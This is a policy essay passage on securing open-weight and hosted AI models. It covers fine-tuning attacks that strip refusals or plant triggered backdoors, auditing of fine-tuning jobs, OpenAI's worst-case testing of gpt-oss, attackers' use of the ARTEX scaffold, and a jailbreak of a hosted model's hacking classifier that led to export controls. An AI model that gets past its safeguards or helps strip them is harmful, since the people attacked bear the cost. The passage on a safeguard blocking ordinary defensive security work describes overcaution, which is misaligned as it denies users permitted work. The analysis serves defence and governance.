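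In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences. They searched for the settings that made each attack most harmful without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge by more than 10%. At least one attack succeeded against every model. TAR made the worst result somewhat less harmful, but it also greatly reduced the model's general knowledge score. Before any attack, the model scored about 18% with TAR and about 45% without it.

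A simpler problem is that an attacker can keep training the model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six defences to four models and continued the same attack through three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, with the most aggressive training setting, the defended models scored within 0.013 of the undefended one.

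The one clear exception was a defence called VAA, which kept the harmfulness of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model started with much lower general ability (43% against 66%). In some other runs, harmfulness rose but the model also lost a lot of general ability, which would make it less useful to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once per setting, and they can't tell whether VAA would withstand a longer attack.

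The developer has to choose a defence before release, but the attacker can study the released model and then decide how long to train. A defence built to withstand 1,000 training steps gives little assurance at 2,000. All fifteen defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed prepare the model for a limited attacker, and nothing enforces that limit once the weights are public.

The same defences can work better when somebody enforces a limit. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, though another model's harmfulness was still 0.41. Neither of the two defences in that experiment withstood the full-strength attack.

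### Controls on hosted fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning for a hosted model can enforce limits on how customers modify it. It can screen the training data, test the finished model and find out who the customer is. It can also add safety examples during training or repair the model afterwards, which nobody can force the owner of a downloaded copy to do. The company can also keep separate classifiers running alongside the tuned model, like those on Anthropic's Fable 5.

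Screening the training data catches openly dangerous examples, but a customer can disguise harmful data as innocent. Standard safety tests of the tuned model can also miss harmful behaviour. According to *CANARY* (2026), even when as little as 1% of the data is harmful, a model can learn hidden bad behaviour that appears only in response to particular prompts. The paper proposes comparing the model's internal activity before and after tuning, and reports that this reveals traces of the harmful training before the model gives any harmful answers.

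Another approach is to have an AI agent investigate each fine-tuning job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, 2025), the agent could inspect the training data and question the model from before and after tuning, then gave the job a risk score. Across more than 1,400 audits of eight kinds of attack and five harmless models, the best version caught 56.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless jobs. It caught some disguised attacks that had passed both data screening and safety tests.

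Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and ten of them are malicious. An auditor with those error rates would flag about six of the malicious jobs and 100 harmless ones. Staff could review those 106 jobs by hand, but about four malicious jobs would go undetected.

Vetting customers makes it harder for a rejected attacker to open another account and try again. If a malicious job costs $200 and the auditor's chance of catching it is the same each time, a lone user with $500 can afford two attempts and has a 68% chance that at least one succeeds. If the provider requires a verified business account and a convincing fake costs $1,000, that user can't afford even one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such "know your customer" checks as a way to monitor use and grant access selectively. The checks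 burden students and small companies, so a provider might reserve the strictest ones for its most capable models.

### How to credit a defence

A regulator should credit a defence for the modifications it makes too expensive for an actor to afford. Let *C* be the cost of the cheapest change that raises a model's hazard above the limit *T*. The model passes for an actor with budget *b* if *C* is greater than *b*. The size of the increase in cost doesn't matter in itself. For example, a defence that raises the cost of an attack tenfold, from $5 to $50, is worthless against an actor with a $500 budget.

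Suppose the retailer publishes its model's weights with a new defence that raises the price of the dangerous fine-tune from $200 to $20,000. The other prices and the limit of 20 are unchanged from the earlier example, so adding the scaffold still costs another $500. All the figures are invented.

| | Lone user | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $500 | $100,000 |
| Largest hazard without the defence | 57 | 76 |
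| Largest hazard with the defence | 15 | 76 |
| Verdict without the defence | Fail | Fail |
| Verdict with the defence | Pass | Fail |

With the defence, the most dangerous option the lone user can afford is the $50 jailbreak, which gives a hazard of 15. The criminal group can still afford the fine-tune and the scaffold, so the defence only raises their costs. Whether the retailer gets credit for the defence depends on which of the two actors the rule is about.

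However, the defence could still fail against the lone user, because the criminal group could break it and post the modified model online. People do share such models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. A group that had spent $20,000 might prefer to sell its version or keep it secret, but a regulator shouldn't rely on that. For open weights, it should judge a defence against the budget of the best-funded actor who is likely to publish the result. It should therefore give the retailer's defence no credit unless it has good reason to think that nobody with $20,000 would share the modified model.

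A provider that hosts its customers' tuned models has less of this problem, because customers never receive the tuned weights. If a customer gets a dangerous version past the checks, the provider can delete that version when it finds out.

Crediting a defence also requires a trustworthy estimate of *C*, and developers' own tests have often been too optimistic. Casper and colleagues note that research papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but in tests by other teams the best defence resisted only several hundred steps. Someone other than the developer should therefore test the defence and translate the number of steps into money, time and skill. The tester should keep attacking until the budget runs out, as Zloczower and colleagues recommend, and track the model's general ability throughout. *TamperTest* is a framework for this kind of continuous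 measurement.

The tester also has to look for the cheapest route, which may not be fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* warns that users who run their own copy may have much cheaper options. If one of those costs $300, then *C* is $300, however well the model resists fine-tuning. Combined defences need to be tested together for the same reason. In *Deep Ignorance*, models with both data filtering and circuit breaking resisted several attacks separately but failed when attacks were combined.

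Qi and colleagues suggest modeling the resulting certificate on the security ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or different tools, and buyers can decide whether 15 minutes is enough. A certificate for an AI model could likewise state the modification budget that the testers assumed.

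The certificate should also have an expiry date. If the cost of breaking the retailer's defence halves every nine months, it will fall from $20,000 to $500 in about four years. A certificate for the lone user could reasonably last three years, because breaking the defence would still cost $1,250 at the end of that period. This assumes that nobody publishes a shortcut or a broken copy before then.

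## Deciding whether to publish model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone who downloads them choose the configuration, and it can't undo that decision later. It therefore has to check the model before release, starting with the most dangerous version that a stranger could plausibly make.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They note that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Those refusal rates are evidence only about the model's current configuration.

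Their imagined attacker can't train a comparable model from scratch, but has machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and at least $1 million to spend on computing. That modification budget is much larger than the criminal group's $100,000 in the earlier form, but far below the state's $50 million.

The team first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it public, internal and newly made biology material, including practice at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, exercises in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model could use a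 command line and a browser, but the team blocked websites that carried the solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

They compared the result with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and, in biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run four more biology tests.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
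|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Diagnosing failed experiments | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3–5 points above DeepSeek with a browser |
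| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not tested |
| Simulated computer networks | Both 0% without hints | Not tested |

Test results for the released version can be misleading. On the long-answer test, the released version scored 0 because it refused to answer, whereas the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned version still scored below the experts' 54%.

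The hacking training achieved very little. The original model had never refused these challenges, so the training had no refusals to remove, and the fine-tuned model didn't try to use its browser in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands. An attacker can keep trying, but the team estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably get noticed first.

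According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's score.

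Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably overstated its lead over other open models. They may also have underestimated the worst case, since they used small training sets and simple scaffolds and didn't add back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out before training. That last omission may matter little, because o4-mini, whose biology data hadn't been filtered in the same way, did about as well on biology once its refusals had been removed by the same method.

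A bigger weakness is the choice of o3 for comparison. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI rated o3 below High. How reassuring that is depends on how far below High o3 was. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

### What METR's review changed

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to comment on the method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and results from a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions and marked six as urgent.

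OpenAI acted on most of the urgent recommendations. It corrected ProtocolQA, which had been overestimating performance, and reran every model on the new version. It also added the training on protocol errors, specified what resources its imagined attacker had, and reported results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed, so readers could distinguish refusal from inability. METR cared about ProtocolQA in particular because o3 had already beaten the experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests, so this one test might have decided whether a model counted as High.

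OpenAI counted nine suggestions as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of the six urgent suggestions done and the sixth partly addressed. OpenAI adopted two of METR's six suggestions for additional tests.

The unfinished item was a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI publicly answered that it uses a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore confirm that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not that either model was below the threshold for High.

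METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI didn't ask it whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The threat model left out richer actors, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the result for others to build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its write-up. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

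### The marginal-risk ratchet

OpenAI's comparison with other open models tests marginal risk. This standard is sensible for a single release, but over several releases it can allow a large total increase in risk, because each new model raises the baseline for the next.

Suppose a regulator lets developers publish any model that scores at most 5 percentage points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous ability. Suppose also that the best open model scores 30%, and that five developers, one after another, each publish a model that scores 4 points higher than the one before. The best open model would then score 50%, although every release followed the rule.

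| Release | Score | Added by this release | Added since the start | Marginal limit of 5 points | Fixed limit of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 4 | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 38% | 4 | 8 | Pass | Pass |
| Third | 42% | 4 | 12 | Pass | Pass |
| Fourth | 46% | 4 | 16 | Pass | Fail |
| Fifth | 50% | 4 | 20 | Pass | Fail |

Every developer followed the rule, and together they added 20 points, four times what the regulator would have allowed any one of them to add. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

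Noisy tests make the problem worse. If each model attempts 200 tasks and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so a gain of 4 points is indistinguishable from no gain. A regulator who objected only to statistically clear increases would approve all five releases and notice the rise only by comparing the last model with the starting point.

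One fix is a fixed limit, as in the last column. Another is to freeze the baseline at a stated date and limit the total increase since then. If the allowance were 10 points, the third release would fail. But a frozen baseline eventually goes out of date. If a foreign company publishes a model that scores 50%, the rule would still stop a domestic developer from publishing one that scores 46%, even though anyone could download the stronger model.

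### When an equivalent model is already available

Defenders of open weights think this happens often. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that policymakers should ask whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only who can get it easily. Its test case is Anthropic's Mythos, a model announced in April 2026 that found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser. By early July, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai had a model, GLM-5.2, that was almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws.

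The gap has closed quickly in ordinary programming too. Early in 2026, the Centre for Future Generations put the best open models about 15% behind closed ones. In July, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, within a day of its release, had taken first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for building web pages.

Once an equally capable model is free to download, withholding another one mostly hurts legitimate users. This argument doesn't apply to a frontier developer whose model has no downloadable equivalent. If a rival would need another three months to catch up, withholding the weights gives everyone else three months to fix their software.

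What counts as an equivalent also matters. OpenAI used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests as a rough upper limit on what attackers could get by jailbreaking hosted models. But a provider can monitor a hosted model's users and withdraw the model, so the danger from it may be temporary. A regulator that uses that danger as the baseline for an open release allows a permanent risk on the basis of a temporary one.

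A regulator should therefore accept a rival model as equivalent only if people can download it, run it at a similar cost, and make it equally dangerous with the same amount of fine-tuning. For harms on the scale of mass casualties, the regulator should also keep a fixed limit. But if downloadable models have already passed that limit, enforcing it against one more developer achieves very little, and the effort would be better spent on defences.

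### What attackers have done with open models

Real misuse gives some evidence on how much open weights matter. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed hacking scaffolds combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell unauthorised access to hosted models). It had seen no new kinds of weakness, and thought ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The attacks were also easy to detect because they were noisy.

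ARTEX was the scaffold getting the most attention. A Chinese engineer published it in the summer of 2026 for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes attacks on banks, governments, hospitals and other targets. In some of these attacks, it took less than three hours to get from first contact to privileged access. Attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

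ARTEX has no model of its own. Users connect it to one, which can be Claude or GPT as well as DeepSeek or Kimi. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the systems that investigators examined. The FBI attributes this to their mix of ability and low price, and to their lack of visible safeguards when a user described the work as security testing.

These attackers apparently didn't need to alter any weights. The models already produced the help the attackers wanted in their current configuration, and the dangerous modification was a scaffold that anyone could download. Because ARTEX connects to outside model providers, some attackers may have been paying someone else to host an open model. A host could cut those customers off, but they could move to another host or run the model on their own machines.

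It is unclear how many of the attacks would have happened without open models. Some attackers would have bought stolen access to hosted models instead, at a higher price and with a greater risk of losing it. The NCSC said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, which suggests that open models mostly made existing attacks cheaper and faster. Even so, gpt-oss scored 0% on simulated networks without hints in 2025, and about a year later criminals were using open models to break into real networks. A release decision based on the 2025 results would need to be reconsidered for any newer model.

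ARTEX also shows how little withdrawing a tool achieves. Its developer took it down on October 8, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition reportedly kept spreading (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

All of this concerns hacking. It says little about biology, where defenders can't install a patch overnight and a single success could be catastrophic.

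### Releasing in stages

A developer can open up a model in stages instead of choosing between secrecy and publication at the start. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. For example, a developer could first let outside testers fine-tune the model, then offer it as a hosted service, then sell supervised fine-tuning, and only then publish the weights. It can stop or go back at any point before publishing them.

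Waiting lets the examiner measure some of a model's improvement instead of guessing it. The hosted model in the earlier example completed 32% of a set of hacking tasks, against a limit of 50%. Suppose that after six months of hosting, the best public scaffolds have raised its score to 41%. If it gains another 9 points in the next six months, it will reach the limit within a year of its launch. That is a strong reason not to publish weights that people will use for three years.

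Developers can't learn everything from a hosted stage, because attackers behave differently when a provider is watching. Some developers might add a stage where they send the weights to vetted universities. That helps researchers, but a single leak would turn it into full publication, so the developer should run the complete worst-case test before that stage.

Delay also has a drawback, because researchers and small companies have to wait, and a model can fall behind in six months. Releasing a model that has fallen behind is less valuable, but it also adds less marginal risk.

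### Who signs off

A group of OpenAI's own staff reviewed the evidence, and the company then decided whether to release the model. The staff may have been conscientious, but the company wanted to release it and was the only party that knew where the danger threshold was.

To reduce this problem, METR suggests that a developer should ideally publish its thresholds and not change them for each new model. Since new tests keep appearing, METR would also accept regular updates, as long as the developer shows them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the evaluation. A rule could also require the reviewers to see the final results, not just a trial run on another model, and give someone outside the company's product side the power to refuse.

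The US government has mostly stayed out of the decision to publish weights. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the voluntary federal review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models from American companies, and that the White House has no plans to publish the review framework. The exemption seems backwards, because nobody can fix these models after release.

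In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect China to let companies publish basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review, and keep the most sensitive models inside the country.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Much of the industry objected in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Masnick (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed they hadn't, and that Anthropic still had not signed.

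Anthropic's chief executive replied three days after the letter, writing in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated such a ban. Amodei argued that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Anthropic and Nvidia agree on less than the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) suggests.

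Amodei wants safety tests to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where an attacker might be able to weaponise a virus quickly but a defence takes years. Masnick thinks Anthropic's proposals would remove most of what makes open models useful. Nvidia's and Anthropic's positions both suit their businesses, since Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones.

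Applying the same test to open and closed models can still affect them differently, depending on which configuration the examiner tests. The retailer's model from the earlier example passes in its current configuration whether or not the weights are public, but under an attainable-configuration rule with a $500 budget, only the hosted version passes. Amodei's post doesn't settle which test the law should use, though that choice would determine how many open models the law permits.

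Supporters of open weights worry about the stricter version. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems aren't inherently less secure, and that US rules penalising them would let other countries take the lead in open models. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) says activists need open models to resist authoritarian governments. These benefits belong in *B*, the lost benefit in the earlier calculation, although nobody has a good way to measure them.

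### Free speech and export controls

A licensing scheme in the United States would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Weights resemble speech in that researchers publish them partly to share their findings, as they do with papers. But nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and learn an idea from them, and people mostly download the file to run it. A cautious legislator would set a short deadline for the government's decision, require the government to justify a refusal with test results, and give the developer a quick appeal to a court.

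Export law has not yet addressed the question. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first export controls on model weights, in a rule often called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered only closed models, as Just Security explains. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. A company could also have escaped the rule by publishing its weights.

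The rule had no practical effect. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and its Bureau of Industry and Security formally did so in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* confirms that the department never enforced the rule.

Extending export controls to open weights would be difficult. Just Security expects such controls to be porous, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can work only at certain points, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Amodei would focus on the chips needed for training, which could slow down a foreign developer but would not affect a model already on thousands of hard drives.

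### Depending on other countries' models

Governments outside the United States and China worry about whose models they will depend on. An article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, compares China's open models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its own network. Even if a country gets model weights for free, it still needs chips, software and services to use them.

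Hosted American models carry a more immediate risk, because customers can lose access to them. After a US export directive in June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its models for customers worldwide. The government later reversed the decision, but another Lawfare article describes a lasting loss of trust. It reports that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, was advising customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Open weights have a clear advantage here. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, which is a problem if the model is dangerous but also stops a government from taking away a useful one.

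That advantage covers only models already published, and China may publish fewer. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) found that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance openness against control. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access, possibly including a ban on public release.

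On October 16 the Chinese government published draft export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among the additions. The draft would ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a hosted model over the internet. The US directive in June restricted hosted access, while the January 2025 rule exempted open weights. China's draft is closer to regulating a system by what it can be changed into, since it is stricter where the foreign user would control the model.

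*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS's analysis of the draft, describes a potential shift away from China's long support for open models. If the final controls stop Chinese companies from publishing their best weights, a business that relies on Kimi K3 could keep its copy but might never get the successor. American developers would also find it harder to argue that withholding a model is pointless because a Chinese company will soon publish one just as good.

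## Judging a hosted model by what a jailbreak can unlock

A regulator who hears of a jailbreak has more choices with a hosted model than with published weights. In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak of Anthropic's hosted model Fable 5 by imposing export controls that made the model unavailable to everyone for 18 days.

### One model in two configurations

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, both built on the same model. Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The danger of a jailbreak therefore depends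 on how much of that ability it gives to someone using Fable 5.

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials two days after the release.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could access either model. That included foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to do this.

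Two weeks later, Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it, and limiting access to known users is also a safeguard. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

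In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The law firm represented a customer suing over the order, but its description of the terms is consistent with the earlier letter, in which Lutnick also reserved the right to change his mind.

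### What each side had to go on

President Trump's adviser David Sacks gave the government's version on X. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

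Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review by other agencies and said the law didn't require one.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding from the start, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor flaws that were already known. It later found in tests that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit.

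Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and concluded that the researchers had been doing defensive work. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) quotes her as saying these were "capabilities defenders needed". It was a jailbreak, since the prompts got past a safeguard, but she had a good case that the safeguard was blocking ordinary security work. Anthropic had shown her the findings, so she wasn't a jointly chosen reviewer. More than 80 other security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

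The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what the jailbreak unlocked. If weaker models can do the same work, switching off Fable 5 takes very little away from attackers. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report can repeat it.

The government could reply that the particular flaws hardly matter, because an outsider had got past the safeguards restricting access to Mythos 5's abilities within days of release. This would be alarming if a narrow bypass were usually a step towards a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and one narrow bypass is weak evidence that they had missed one.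 CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) mentions reports of jailbreaks by several other companies, so officials may have had more to worry about than Amazon's finding, although Anthropic understood that the government had received only one report.

Anthropic also raised the overbreadth objection. It warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses.

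### Suspicions about Mythos 5

A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, whose users already had most of what a jailbreak could give them. Several news outlets reported other reasons, all based on unnamed sources.

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. According to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, summarising Wired's reporting, the White House had separately told Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, a South Korean Glasswing partner, over its alleged ties to China. Anthropic did so immediately, and SK Telecom denied having such ties.

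Two White House officials told The Washington Post that the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. If so, officials were considering controls well before Amazon's researchers could have tested the public version of Fable 5.

A test on classified government systems also got a lot of attention. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on June 11 that Mythos had broken into almost all of them within hours. An official later told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, that the model had identified certain flaws within hours but hadn't necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The official didn't link the test to the export controls. The testers may well have used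 an earlier version, since Mythos 5 had been out for only two days when Warner spoke.

Worries about who had access to Mythos 5 therefore probably influenced the decision, but no official has confirmed this on the record. A better filter on Fable 5 would not address those worries. If the wrong partner has access to a model, the provider can remove that partner, as Anthropic did with SK Telecom.

### Whether using a model is an export

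Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. His letter applied to every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters are fairly routine for chip companies but usually concern particular customers.

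Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second ground is a regulation on goods that might be diverted to military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had no precedent for using this regulation to restrict people from every other country too.

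A harder legal question is whether anything was exported at all, since users of a hosted model never receive its weights. The department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's possible defense that a foreign company with access to Fable 5 could copy its abilities through distillation and so gradually obtain the technology. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States already exempts compiled software, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it.

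Members of Congress asked similar questions. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the 2018 law's public notice process and requested an explanation of its technical evaluation.

Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software with Anthropic's models and has employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful.

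Lutnick's letter is also somewhat at odds with the executive order President Trump had signed ten days earlier, on June 2, which made the government's review of new models voluntary and avoided licensing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers can also help the government choose the trusted partners that get early access to those models.

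The letter didn't breach the executive order, because Lutnick relied on a separate law and the order leaves existing powers intact. But the letter made the voluntary process look much less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process. Taking part hadn't protected Anthropic, which had let the government test Fable 5 before release and had received its approval, according to a person close to the company who spoke to Reuters.

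### Where a classifier draws the line

Anthropic got Fable 5 back by changing one safeguard, a classifier that checks requests and answers for signs of hacking. Anthropic has published the four categories of request the classifier is supposed to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
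| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

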